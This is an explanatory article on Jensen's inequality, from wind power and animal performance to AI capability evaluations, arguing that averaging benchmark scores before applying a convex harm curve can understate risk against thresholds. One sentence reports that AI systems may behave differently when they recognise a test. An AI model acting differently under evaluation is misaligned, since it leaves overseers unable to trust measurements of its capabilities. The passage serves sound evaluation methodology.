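# Jensen's inequality in AI capability evaluations: when an average score misstates risk

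## Why the order of averaging matters

Jensen's inequality applies when one quantity depends on another along a curve that bends upward. The output at the average input is then never more than the average of the outputs, and it is usually less. Engineers run into this when they estimate wind power, and ecologists when they estimate how animals cope with changing temperatures. It may also matter for AI safety, because developers average a system's results on many tasks into a score and use it to help judge whether the system needs more safeguards.

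Wind gives a simple example. Suppose it blows at 4 metres per second for an hour and at 12 for the next, so the mean speed is 8. The energy in wind rises with the cube of its speed, so calculating from the mean speed gives 8³, or 512 in arbitrary units. But the first hour contributes 4³, or 64, and the second contributes 12³, or 1,728. The mean of those two is 896, so the calculation from the mean speed misses 43% of the energy. The mean speed and the cube law are both correct, and the error comes only from averaging before cubing.

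The power of wind grows with the cube of its speed. Life Itself's *Wind II*, an online copy of a chapter from David MacKay's book on sustainable energy, derives this law from the air that passes through a hoop facing the wind. The mass of air passing through each second is proportional to the wind's speed, v, and each kilogram carries ½v² of energy. Multiplying the two gives a power of ½ρv³ for each square metre of hoop, where ρ is the density of air, about 1.3 kilograms per cubic metre. At 4 metres per second, 5.2 kilograms pass through each square metre every second, each carrying 8 joules, which makes about 42 watts. At 12 metres per second, 15.6 kilograms pass through, each carrying 72 joules, which makes about 1,123 watts. Tripling the speed brings three times the air and nine times the energy per kilogram, so the power goes up 27 times, and an hour at 12 metres per second carries 96%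 of the combined energy of that hour and an hour at 4.

MacKay's advice is to find the mean of the cubes and not the cube of the mean. The gap can be much wider than 43%. In the example that Plus' *Blowin' in the wind* (2008) gives, the wind blows at 20 metres per second half the time and drops to nothing for the other half, and the output is four times that of a steady 10. (A real turbine's output follows an S-shaped curve and not a pure cube, as UBC Math's *Wind Energy* explains, so these figures describe the wind and not the electricity.)

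### Jensen's inequality

A curve is convex if it bends upward, so that equal steps in the input add more and more output. A concave curve bends downward. A chord, the straight line between two points on a curve, lies on or above the curve when the curve is convex, which proves Jensen's inequality for two values.

On a graph of the wind example, with speed on the horizontal axis and its cube on the vertical axis, a chord joins the points for speeds of 4 and 12. The chord's midpoint is at a speed of 8 and a height of 896, the average of the two outputs, 64 and 1,728. The curve's height at 8 is only 512, the output of the average speed. The error is the vertical gap between the chord and the curve. If the wind spends unequal time at the two speeds, the point moves along the chord. With three hours at 4 for every hour at 12, the mean speed is 6, where the chord's height is 480 and the curve's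 is 216.

For any number of values, with f as the convex function, the inequality reads:

f(λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ) ≤ λ₁f(x₁) + … + λₙf(xₙ)

The x's are the values and the λ's are their weights, such as the share of time the wind spends at each speed. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Jensen inequality*, the two sides are equal only if all the values are the same or f is a straight line. For a concave function the inequality reverses, and the output at the average value is higher than the average output.

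Jensen's inequality for many values follows from the case of two. *Sur les fonctions convexes et les inégalités entre les valeurs moyennes* (Jensen, 1906) defines convexity by the midpoint case alone: the function at the midpoint of two values is at most the average of the function at each. Applying this to two pairs, and then to their midpoints, proves the result for four values, and another round proves it for eight. For three values, we add a fourth equal to their mean, m. The result for four then gives f(m) ≤ [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + f(x₃) + f(m)]/4. Subtracting f(m)/4 from both sides and multiplying by 4/3 gives the result for three. Repeating some values gives unequal weights, and if the function is continuous, a limiting argument extends the result to the remaining weights.

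Jensen presented the inequality to the Danish Mathematical Society in January 1905. He later learned that Otto Hölder had proved it for finite sums in 1889, and he acknowledged Hölder in an addendum. Hölder's proof, which Maligranda reproduces, uses Taylor's formula and requires a function whose second derivative exists and is never negative. Jensen's version doesn't need derivatives, and it extends to integrals, so it covers quantities that change continuously, such as wind speed. Not needing derivatives is useful for thinking about harm, because a curve that stays at zero up to some level of skill and then rises in a straight line is convex but has no derivative at its corner.

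The direction of the error depends on where the values fall. Denny (2019), in *Performance in a variable world*, describes an animal whose body is at 21°C for twelve hours at night and 31°C for twelve hours by day. Its average performance is lower than it would be at a constant 26°C, because the curve of performance against temperature is concave there. Near the coldest temperature the animal can survive, the curve is convex and variation raises average performance. Biologists call the mistake of ignoring these effects of variation the "fallacy of the average".

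### From test scores to harm

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, usually a set of tasks that end in success or failure. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. In one of its examples, an agent, which is an AI system that works through many steps with software tools, has to fix a login page that accepts empty passwords. Automatic tests then check whether the page rejects them. Each attempt at a task is a run, which Anthropic calls a "trial". A system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another.

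*New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that evaluators often report a single accuracy figure, the proportion of correct outputs across a whole benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks).

Converting that number into a risk requires a harm curve, a function that maps a level of capability to expected harm. The term isn't standard, but people do build such functions. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate how evidence such as benchmark scores maps onto the factors in a model of an attack, including the chance that each of the attacker's tactics works. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a reason to expect the curve's shape to differ between harms. Within one category of harmful content, doubling a model's failure rate doubles the number of times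 users can expect to see such content, which is a linear relationship. But doubling the failure rate on prompts about extremism may far more than double the harm, because some risks spread through society nonlinearly. This is an argument for a convex curve in some cases, though the paper doesn't measure the curve.

A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator requires a decision or a safeguard. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use the term more narrowly, for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and call a limit on what a system can do a capability threshold. They consider limits on risk better founded in principle but much harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies use limits on risk to help set limits on capability, and then rely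 mainly on the capability limits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks, though the frameworks' exact rules vary.

There are two ways to turn many scores into one estimate of harm. Averaging first means taking the mean score and applying the harm curve to it. Converting first means applying the harm curve to each score and taking the mean of the results. The averaging error is the convert-first result minus the average-first result, which in the wind example is 896 minus 512, or 384. When the error is positive, averaging first understates the harm.

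The order of averaging could change a decision. Suppose an AI system can carry out any one step of a cyberattack with a 20% chance against half of all targets and a 60% chance against the other half. An attack does damage only if three independent steps in a row succeed, so the harm curve is again the cube of the success rate. Averaging first gives a mean success rate of 40% and a 6.4% chance of a damaging attack. Converting each success rate to a chance of damage first gives 0.8% for the hard targets and 21.6% for the easy ones, a mean of 11.2%. If the limit is 10%, the system passes only when the success rates are averaged first.

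The problem remains when the limit is stated in terms of capability. Someone who wanted to keep the chance of damage below 10%, and assumed that a system was equally good against every target, would set the capability threshold at a success rate of about 46%. The system in the example averages 40%, so it would stay under the threshold even though its chance of causing damage is above 10%.

If the attacker instead gets three tries and needs only one to work, averaging first gives a 78% chance of success and converting first gives 71%, so averaging first now overstates the danger. Anthropic uses pass^k for the chance that all of k runs succeed and pass@k for the chance that at least one does. For two or more runs, pass^k is a convex function of the success rate and pass@k is a concave one. Averaging the same scores first can therefore understate or overstate the risk, depending on whether the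 harm requires every run to succeed or only one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that systems may behave differently when they recognise a test. The averaging error is separate from these problems and would remain even if every score were exactly right. No published study appears to have measured this error for an AI risk threshold, so for now any figure has to come from calculations on data gathered for other purposes.

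### Over what does the average run?

A single score can be an average over tasks, runs, or groups of people or uses, and variation may affect risk differently in each case. In Denny's example of animals, variation in temperature over time narrows the range of temperatures that an individual can survive, while variation between individuals widens the range of average temperatures at which a population can live.

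Variation across tasks is the closest match to variation in wind speed. If a system is much better at some tasks than at others, and that difference carries over to real targets, it makes sense to convert each task's score to risk before averaging, for the same reason that it makes sense to cube each hour's wind speed before averaging.

Repeated runs need more care because differences between them may be measurement noise. Suppose a system has a fixed 50% chance of success at some step, and harm requires three successes in a row. The true chance of harm is 12.5%. An evaluator tries the step twice and sees one success and one failure. Averaging the results and then cubing gives 0.5³, or 12.5%, which is correct. Cubing each result first gives 1 and 0, which average to 50%, four times the true chance. The two results differ only because the evaluator tested a fixed capability a limited number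 of times, and cubing before averaging counts that noise as risk. If the system's chance of success did change between occasions, that part of the difference would be real variation and would belong in the calculation.

Two sets of tasks can have the same mean score but differ in how much results vary between questions and between repeated attempts at the same question. NIST describes a group of language models that averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question but were more consistent when a model repeated the same question. The logic questions showed the opposite pattern, and the average score doesn't distinguish the two.

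Evaluations with people often average uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. A modest average could come from everyone gaining a little or from a few people gaining a great deal, and the second is worse if the harm curve is convex. How people use a system also determines the weights in the average. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses, in theory, systems whose reliability is uneven across neighbouring tasks. It compares a benchmark that counts each region of the task space once, whatever its size, with the experience of users, who land more often in the large regions. In its baseline case, the benchmark's estimate of average reliability is twice as optimistic as it should be. Converting scores to harm before averaging doesn't fix this, because the weights (the λ's) are wrong.

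## What the mathematics says about the sign and size of the error

The averaging error depends on how sharply the harm curve bends and how widely the scores spread, and a short calculation can estimate it from these two quantities.

Write μ for the mean score and σ² for the variance, the mean squared distance of the scores from μ. The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the scores. Close to μ, a parabola follows almost any smooth curve f:

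f(x) ≈ f(μ) + f′(μ)(x − μ) + ½f″(μ)(x − μ)²

Here f′(μ) is the slope of the curve at the mean, and f″(μ), the second derivative, is the rate at which the slope changes there. It is positive where the curve bends upward and negative where it bends downward. Now take the mean of both sides over all the scores. The slope term drops out, because distances above the mean cancel distances below it, and the mean of (x − μ)² is σ² by definition. That leaves:

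mean of f(x) ≈ f(μ) + ½f″(μ)σ²

Let f convert a score to a risk, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Converting each score to a risk and then averaging gives roughly f(μ) + ½f″(μ)σ², while averaging the scores first gives f(μ). The averaging error is therefore roughly ½f″(μ)σ², which has the same sign as f″(μ) and quadruples when σ doubles.

For wind at 4 and 12 metres per second, the mean is 8 and each speed differs from it by 4, so the variance is 16. The second derivative of v³ is 6v, which is 48 at the mean. Half the product of 48 and 16 is 384, which exactly matches the error from the direct calculation.

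The estimate matches the true error that well only because the two speeds get equal time. Denny points out in *The fallacy of the average* that the formula is generally exact only for quadratic curves. With three hours at 4 for every hour at 12, the estimate is 216 but the true error is 264. The missing 48 comes from skew, because the hour at 12 lies far above the mean, where the cube bends most sharply, while the three hours at 4 lie slightly below it. Adding the next term in the series, one sixth of the third derivative times the mean cubed distance from μ, supplies the 48. Ecologists also correct for skew in practice. *The role of intraspecific trait variation in driving post‐metamorphic survival* uses both the variance and the skewness of barnacles' body sizes to correct survival estimates based on average size.

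### Limits on the error

The estimate comes with firm limits if the curvature does. Mishra (2026), in *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian*, gives a short proof. Suppose f″ stays between two constants, m and M, over the whole range of the scores. Taylor's theorem says that the parabola formula becomes exact if f″ is taken at some point between x and μ instead of at μ itself. Nobody needs to know which point, because f″ lies between m and M at all of them. Averaging then gives:

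½mσ² ≤ averaging error ≤ ½Mσ²

Between 4 and 12 metres per second, 6v runs from 24 to 72, so the error must lie between 192 and 576. Liao and Berg (2017), in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality*, narrow this range using the gap between the curve and its tangent line at μ. They divide the gap at each x by (x − μ)² and use the smallest and largest of these ratios in place of ½m and ½M. For the cube, the ratio is x + 2μ, which runs from 20 to 28, so the error must lie between 320 and 448.

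The improvement can be much larger than that. Liao and Berg drew 100 random numbers between 10 and 100, and the ratio of their ordinary mean to their geometric mean was 1.15. The cruder bounds on this ratio were 1.03 and 21.7, and the sharper ones were 1.08 and 1.33. Liao and Berg's method also works directly on a finite list of data points, which is what an evaluator usually has.

Even if an evaluator knows only the mean, the error for a convex curve is limited because success rates must lie between 0% and 100%. The error is largest when every score is at one of those two extremes. In the example of the three-step cyberattack, success rates of 20% and 60% averaged 40%, and cubing that average gave a 6.4% chance of damage. A system with the same average could instead succeed every time against 40% of targets and never against the rest, which would make the true chance of damage 40%. A mean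 of 40% is therefore compatible with any chance of damage from 6.4% to 40%.

Denny gives an example in which the simple estimate becomes inaccurate. An animal that tolerates a broad range of temperatures loses 6% of its performance when temperature swings by 3°C either side of 30°C, and 11% when it swings by 4°C. This is about what the formula predicts, since the variance increases by a factor of 16/9. An animal with a narrow range loses 30% and 66%, and the second loss is well above the 53% that scaling by the variance would give. For wide spreads, Denny recommends using a computer to draw many values, convert each one and average the results.

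### Power curves

Suppose harm is proportional to the score raised to some power a. An attack that needs a independent steps to succeed, each with the same chance, has a curve like this. The second derivative of xᵃ is a(a − 1)xᵃ⁻², and dividing the estimated error by the average-first result, μᵃ, gives a simple rule:

relative error ≈ ½a(a − 1)(σ/μ)²

For a cube this is 3(σ/μ)². Ignoring skew, the error therefore stays within about 10% as long as the standard deviation is less than 0.18 of the mean. In the cyberattack example the standard deviation was half the mean, so the correct average was 75% higher than the result of averaging first. The 10% limit falls as the power rises, from 0.32 of the mean for a square to 0.10 for a fifth power.

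The relative error depends on the spread relative to the mean, so the same spread causes a larger error when scores are low. For a cubic, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points gives an error of under 4% around a mean of 90%, but 33% around a mean of 30%. A developer watching for a dangerous capability while scores are still low therefore faces the largest relative error.

### Exponential curves

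When harm grows exponentially with score, each fixed gain in score multiplies harm by the same factor, and the averaging error can be very large. Suppose, hypothetically, that harm rises tenfold for every 10 points and that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 10 points. Harm is then proportional to eᵏˣ, where x is the score and k = ln(10)/10, or about 0.23. For a normal distribution, converting each score to harm and then averaging gives exactly e^(½k²σ²) times the result of averaging the scores first and then converting. Here kσ is about 2.30, so averaging first understates harm by a factor of about 14.2.

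The mean score doesn't appear in that ratio, so a system averaging 30 points and one averaging 60 have the same proportional error. The error does depend heavily on the spread. A standard deviation of 5 points reduces the understatement to a factor of 1.9, and at 2 points the true figure is only 11% higher than the one calculated from the average score. The variance formula is nearly exact at 2 points, but at 10 points it gives a factor of 3.7 instead of 14.

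Most of the extra harm comes from a few very high scores. Physicists have studied this effect because they estimate free-energy differences by averaging exponentials of the work done in repeated experiments. *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values* explains that rare outcomes often dominate such averages, which then converge very slowly as data accumulate. For a normal distribution, *Free-energy estimates from nonequilibrium trajectories under varying-temperature protocols* (2023) shows that the dominant values lie kσ² from the mean (in the notation used here) and that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the variance.

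In the tenfold example that distance is 23 points. Half of the expected harm comes from scores more than 23 points above the mean, and only about 1.1% of scores are that high. A random sample of 30 tasks has a 73% chance of containing none of them. Denny suggests that around 30 random draws are enough to calculate an average over a variable environment, which may be true for a gently curved response to temperature but not for a steep exponential. With a sample that small, an evaluator who converts each score to harm before averaging could still miss half of the expected harm.

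General bounds on the error don't help much here either. On an unlimited range, Liao and Berg's bounds for an exponential are zero and infinity. They show that splitting a standard normal distribution into three equally likely parts raises the lower bound to 0.41, compared with a true error of 0.65, but the upper bound stays infinite. *Bounds on the Jensen Gap, and Implications for Mean-Concentrated Distributions* (2017) derives bounds from how fast a curve grows and how heavy the distribution's tails are. Real scores have a ceiling, which reduces the understatement. If the mean is 85 and any value above 100 counts as 100, the understatement falls from 14-fold to a little over fivefold.

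### S-shaped curves and thresholds

Harm may not keep accelerating as an attacker's skill rises, because the probability of success can't exceed 1 and its curve must eventually flatten. A natural candidate for this curve is the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which starts near 0, rises most steeply at x = 0, where it equals one half, and levels off towards 1. Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings*, gives its second derivative as s(1 − s)(1 − 2s). This is positive when s is below one half and negative when s is above it, so the averaging error changes sign at the midpoint.

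*Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* (Holmes, Arps and Reale, 2026) gives values for the upper half of the logistic curve. At a mean of x = 1, the curve's height is 0.731. If x varies normally around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the true average height is 0.697, so averaging x first overstates it. With a standard deviation of 0.32 the true average is 0.727, and with 0.1 it is 0.731 to three decimal places. The curve is symmetric, so the same differences appear with the opposite sign at a mean of −1. There, with a standard deviation of 1, the true average is 0.303, but averaging x first gives 0.269.

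Further down the curve, the understatement becomes severe relative to the true probability. At a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2, averaging first gives a probability of 0.7%, while the true average is 3.2%. The lower part of an S-shaped curve closely resembles an exponential, and a developer would presumably want to set a limit on a serious harm there, well before success became likely.

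Daunizeau approximates the average height as s(μ/√(1 + 0.368σ²)). In this formula, variation has the same effect as moving the mean towards the midpoint, which flattens the S. Daunizeau reports a relative error below 2% and shows that the approximation is much more accurate than the variance formula when the spread is large. In the example at −5, however, it gives 4.0% instead of 3.2%, so it needs some caution for rare harms.

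A threshold that counts a system as either safe or dangerous is a step function, the extreme case of an S-curve. Suppose harm is 0 for any score under 50 and 1 for any score of 50 or more. Converting each score to harm before averaging then gives the share of scores at or above 50. For normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a formula in *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) gives that share as Φ((μ − 50)/σ), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. If the standard deviation is 10 and the mean is 40, the average harm is 0.16, but averaging the scores first gives 0. If the mean is 60, the average harm is 0.84, and averaging first gives 1.

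The gap can be even wider if the distribution isn't normal. Suppose scores range from 0 to 100 and the dangerous zone starts at 50. The mean can be 40 with 80% of scores in the dangerous zone, if those scores are all exactly 50 and the rest are 0. The mean can be 60 with just over 20% of scores in that zone, if most of the others are barely below 50.

Another convex harm curve stays flat up to a score of 50 and then rises in a straight line, so it bends only at 50. Scores of 60 and 80 produce no averaging error, and neither do scores of 10 and 30. Scores of 30 and 70 do, because their mean of 50 gives zero harm, while the score of 70 gives 20 units. Mishra includes an exact formula for the general case, in which the error adds up the curvature at every level t, weighted by ½(mean of |x − t| − |μ − t|). That weight is zero unless there are scores on both sides of t, so curvature outside the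 range of the scores has no effect on the error.

### Harm as a product of two factors

Sometimes harm depends on two things that both vary, such as an attack's chance of success and the damage it does if it succeeds. The question is then whether high values of one go with high values of the other. Write each factor as its mean plus a deviation and multiply them out. The terms with a single deviation average to zero, which leaves:

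mean of (A × B) = (mean of A) × (mean of B) + covariance of A and B

The averaging error is exactly the covariance of the two factors, however widely they vary. The covariance is the mean product of the factors' deviations from their means. It is positive if the factors tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

Suppose attacks are split evenly between two kinds of target. They have a 10% chance of success against one kind and 50% against the other, and a successful attack does $1 million of damage to one kind and $9 million to the other. Whichever kind is more valuable, the average chance of success is 30% and the average damage from a successful attack is $5 million, so multiplying the averages gives $1.5 million per attack. The true expected damage per attack is $2.3 million if the easier targets are also the more valuable ones, and $0.7 million if the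 more valuable targets are better defended.

Denny uses the result to explain how sea creatures that release eggs and sperm into open water manage to reproduce, even though average concentrations are so low that fertilization should be very inefficient. Turbulence stretches the eggs and sperm into intertwined threads, so places with many eggs tend to have many sperm. Actual fertilization rates can therefore be 100 to 1,000 times higher than the averages imply.

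An AI example comes from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, which proposes estimating users' exposure to harmful content by multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how often requests of that kind occur. It applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which failed to refuse 2% of requests about self-harm, 5% of those about hate, 15% of those for sexual content and 19% of those about violence and extremism. The average failure rate is 10.4%, and the four categories together make up 6.9% of queries in a sample of real conversations. Multiplying those two figures suggests that 0.72% of queries end in a failure. Multiplying category by category and then adding gives 1.28%, because the model fails more often in the commoner categories. (The published frequencies for violence and sexual content appear to have been swapped. Taking them as printed gives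 1.06%, so the direction of the error is the same.)

The same covariance explains why the benchmark in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* shows only half the error that users meet in the baseline case. In that model, the average error within a region of the task space is proportional to the region's width, and so is the number of users who land there. The benchmark averages the widths, but users' average error depends on the average of the squared widths, which exceeds the square of the average width by the variance. In the baseline case, the standard deviation of the widths equals their mean, so this extra term doubles the error. If nobody knows how users spread across tasks, the paper suggests at least reporting how much error rates vary between domains, as a sign of how misleading the plain average might be.

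### Real variation and measurement noise

Converting scores before averaging them counts measurement noise as risk, as the earlier two-run example showed. The variance formula gives the size of that error.

Suppose a system's true ability is 0.5 and harm is the cube of ability, 0.125. An evaluator measures the ability many times, with errors that are symmetric around zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. Cubing each measurement and then averaging gives about 0.125 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.1², or 0.140. That is 12% too high, and taking more measurements won't fix it. For measurement noise like this, it is better to average the measurements before cubing, because their average will be close to 0.5 and its cube close to 0.125.

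Averaging first is only approximately right when measurements are few. *Correcting Convexity Bias in Function and Functional Estimate* (Ma and Ying, 2022) shows that applying a convex curve f to the mean of n noisy observations still overestimates the true value on average, by roughly ½f″ times the noise variance divided by n. With ten measurements, the 12% error falls to 1.2%. But a single run that ends in success or failure is a very noisy measurement. With two runs at a fixed 50% chance of success, the results average 50% only half of the time. A quarter of the time both runs succeed and the estimated harm is 100%, and another quarter of the time both fail and it is zero. Over many such evaluations, the average-first estimate averages 31%, while the true harm is 12.5%. With 100 runs per evaluation, it averages 12.9%.

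Ma and Ying also offer a way to remove most of the remaining bias. The evaluator draws new samples at random from the existing data, applies the curve to each sample's mean, and measures how far the average of the results exceeds the curve's value at the overall mean. Subtracting that excess from the original estimate reduces the expected squared error if there are enough observations and the curvature is strong enough.

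Evaluations in practice contain both real variation and measurement noise. In the earlier example, with success rates of 20% and 60%, the true chance of damage was 11.2%. If each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, converting each score to a chance of damage before averaging gives 12.4% on average, while averaging the scores first gives about 6.4%. Converting first is much closer because the real variance is four times the noise variance. As a rough rule for smooth curves, converting first is more accurate whenever the real variance is larger than the noise variance.

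An evaluator can do better still by converting first and then subtracting the part that noise added. Jochmans and Weidner (2018), in *Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws*, treat this problem for data such as estimates of teachers' effects on their pupils' test scores. They give the leading bias as half the average of f″ times the noise variance. In the example, this bias is 1.2 percentage points, and subtracting it from 12.4% recovers the true 11.2%. The evaluator needs an estimate of the noise variance, which can be obtained from repeated runs.

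The formula doesn't work for thresholds, because a step has no second derivative. Jochmans and Weidner derive the bias another way and find that noise makes the scores look too spread out, which inflates both tails. If true scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 8, the observed scores have a standard deviation of 10, because variances add. About 16% of the observed scores exceed a threshold of 50, compared with only 5% of the true scores. A common remedy, pulling each noisy score towards the mean, improves the individual estimates, but Jochmans and Weidner warn that it doesn't give a better picture of the whole distribution. In this example, the adjusted scores would bunch so tightly around 40 that only 0.3% of them would exceed the threshold.

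### The substitution mean

An evaluator who wants a single score can use the substitution mean, the constant score that would produce the same average harm as the varying scores do. The evaluator converts each score to harm, averages the results, and finds the score that corresponds to that average on the harm curve. Liao and Berg give the general formula, which goes back to Andrey Kolmogorov, as f⁻¹(mean of f(x)), where f is the harm curve in this case.

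For wind at 4 and 12 metres per second, the mean of the cubed speeds is 896, and its cube root is 9.64. A steady wind of 9.64 metres per second carries as much energy as the varying wind, whose ordinary mean speed is 8. The pharmaceutical industry similarly summarises a fluctuating storage temperature as the constant temperature that would degrade a drug by the same amount.

The substitution mean is useful for thresholds because it is in units of capability. In the cyberattack example, the system's ordinary mean of 40% was below the capability threshold of about 46%. Its substitution mean is the cube root of 0.112, or 48%, which is above the threshold, so the system correctly fails. Multiplying the harm at every score by the same constant doesn't change the substitution mean, so an evaluator needs to know the shape of the harm curve but not how many dollars or lives it represents.

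However, the assumed curve must have the right shape. If one success in three tries were enough for the attacker, the same scores of 20% and 60% would have a substitution mean of 34%. For the exponential curve that rises tenfold every 10 points, the substitution mean is 11.5 points above the ordinary mean when the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. A step function has no substitution mean, because every score above the threshold produces the same harm and so the function can't be inverted.

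### When the error is small

Applying a harm curve to the average score gives little error if the curve is nearly straight over the range of the scores or if the scores are close together. How close they must be depends on the curve. If harm grows as the cube of the score, the error stays under 10% when the standard deviation is at most 0.18 of the mean. For the exponential curve in the example, the standard deviation must be at most about 1.9 points.

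A wide spread in observed scores can also produce only a small averaging error, if most of the spread is noise. Suppose harm is proportional to the cube of the score, and the observed scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 times their mean. If all of that variance were real, the averaging error would be 27%. If nine tenths of it is noise, the true error is 2.7%. The calculation also assumes that the harm curve describes individual cases, because a curve fitted to averaged data already contains part of the error.

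Even a large error changes a decision only if the limit lies between the average-first and convert-first results.

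## What wind measurements show

Engineers can measure both wind speed and the power the wind produces, so they can check the averaging error against real output. A standard measure of this error is the energy pattern factor, which is the mean of the cubed wind speeds divided by the cube of the mean speed. Lambert (2010), in *Energy Pattern Factor*, explains that if air density is constant, the factor equals the wind's true mean power divided by the power calculated from the mean speed alone. For an hour at 4 metres per second and an hour at 12, the factor is 896 divided by 512, or 1.75.

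### The energy in the wind

A real site has a whole range of wind speeds, which engineers usually describe with a Weibull distribution. This has a scale, c, which rises with the general strength of the wind, and a shape, k, which controls the spread. The lower k is, the more widely speeds vary relative to their mean. Köse (2025), in *Weibull Parameter Estimation Using Empirical and AI Methods*, gives the probability density of a speed v as:

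f(v) = (k/c) (v/c)^(k−1) e^(−(v/c)^k)

To find the mean of vⁿ, we multiply vⁿ by this density and integrate over all speeds from zero upwards. Substituting u = (v/c)^k turns f(v)dv into e^(−u)du and vⁿ into cⁿu^(n/k). What remains is cⁿ times the integral of u^(n/k)e^(−u), and that integral is the definition of the gamma function, Γ, at 1 + n/k. The mean speed is therefore cΓ(1 + 1/k), and the mean cubed speed is c³Γ(1 + 3/k). Dividing the second by the cube of the first gives:

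energy pattern factor = Γ(1 + 3/k) / Γ(1 + 1/k)³

The scale cancels, so a calm site and a windy one have the same factor if their speeds have the same shape.

| Shape, k | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Energy pattern factor | Share of the energy found from the mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 2.72 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1.40 | 71% |

The variance formula for a cube, 1 + 3(σ/μ)², gives 2.38, 1.82 and 1.40 for the same three shapes. Its result is too low at low k because it ignores skew.

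The factor is large enough to reverse the ranking of two sites. A site with a mean wind speed of 7 metres per second and a shape of 1.5 has 30% more energy in its wind than a site with a mean of 8 and a shape of 3. Patel (1999), in *Weibull Distribution and RMC Speed for Sizing Wind Energy Potential*, proposes comparing sites by their root-mean-cube speed, the cube root of the mean cubed speed, because sites with the same root-mean-cube speed have the same annual energy potential. The root-mean-cube speed, which is the substitution mean for a cubic curve, is 9.8 metres per second at the first site and 9.0 at the second.

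The *Wind Energy Resource Atlas of the United States* maps power density instead of mean speed for the same reason. But many of the weather stations behind it had only paper records, so analysts estimated mean speeds from them by eye and converted these to power by assuming a Rayleigh distribution (a Weibull distribution with k = 2). In Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands, this significantly overestimated wind power above the mountains because the trade winds there are unusually steady. If the true k were 3, for example, the Rayleigh assumption would overstate the power by 36%. The analysts fitted a Weibull distribution to the local data and scaled their estimates down.

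The analysts corrected for the averaging error, but they used a spread of wind speeds from elsewhere, and their estimate was too high instead of too low. An evaluator could make the same mistake by adjusting an AI system's average score for the spread typical of other systems.

The energy pattern factor is also a poor guide to the rest of the distribution. Engineers sometimes use it to estimate the Weibull shape parameter k, and Köse tests one formula for this, k = 1 + 3.69/(factor)². For the three factors in the table, the formula gives 1.50, 2.01 and 2.87, so it works well when speeds follow a Weibull distribution. But at four weather stations near İzmir in Turkey, methods that used this factor matched the recorded speeds less well than methods that used the mean and standard deviation, probably because cubing gives the strongest winds most of the weight. That weighting is right for calculating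 the energy in the wind, but a turbine can't use all the energy in a strong wind.

### From wind to electricity

A turbine's power curve relates wind speed to electrical output. The turbine produces nothing until the wind reaches a cut-in speed. Above that, output rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed until it approaches rated power, the most the turbine is designed to produce, and then levels off. The curve is convex at low speeds and concave near rated power, so the averaging error should change sign along it, as on any S-shaped curve.

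McCandless and Haupt (2019) measured this error for wind farms in *The super-turbine wind power conversion paradox*. Forecasters often predict one average wind speed for a whole farm and convert it to power as if every turbine had that speed, which McCandless and Haupt call the super-turbine method. The alternative is to convert each turbine's wind speed to power before averaging.

They simulated a farm of 100 turbines, each with a rated power of 2 megawatts (MW), or 2,000 kilowatts (kW). For each mean speed, they drew 100 wind speeds, one per turbine, from a normal distribution and converted them to power with a smooth curve fitted to a manufacturer's data. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of two standard deviations between turbines, 1 and 2 metres per second. The table gives the averaging error, which is positive where the super-turbine method underestimates output.

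| Mean speed (metres per second) | Error in kW per turbine, standard deviation 1 | Error in kW per turbine, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +30 | +31 |
| 7 | +36 | +84 |
| 8 | +34 | +82 |
| 9 | +2 | −6 |
| 10 | −34 | −120 |
| 11 | −61 | −166 |
| 12 | −41 | −137 |
| 13 | −15 | −41 |

The error changes sign at about 9 metres per second, where the curve stops bending upward and starts bending downward. It is largest at 11 metres per second, where the super-turbine method overestimates output by about 3% with the smaller spread and 8% with the larger one. McCandless and Haupt calculate these percentages from the farm's full capacity of 200 MW, not its current output, which makes the errors at low speeds look less important than they are. At 7 metres per second, a 2 MW turbine produces well under half its rated power, so an error of 84 kW is more than 8% of its output.

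The variance formula predicts that doubling the standard deviation will quadruple the error. In the simulation the error at 10 metres per second grew 3.5 times, but at 11 it grew only 2.7 times and at 7 only 2.3 times. With the larger spread, many turbines have speeds on a part of the curve that bends less or bends the other way, which offsets some of the error. (At 6 metres per second the error hardly grew at all, possibly because the fitted curve describes the lowest speeds poorly.)

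Over a year, underestimates in light winds would partly cancel overestimates in strong winds, but an error in either direction is a problem when forecasting the next hour.

### The Kuwait wind farm

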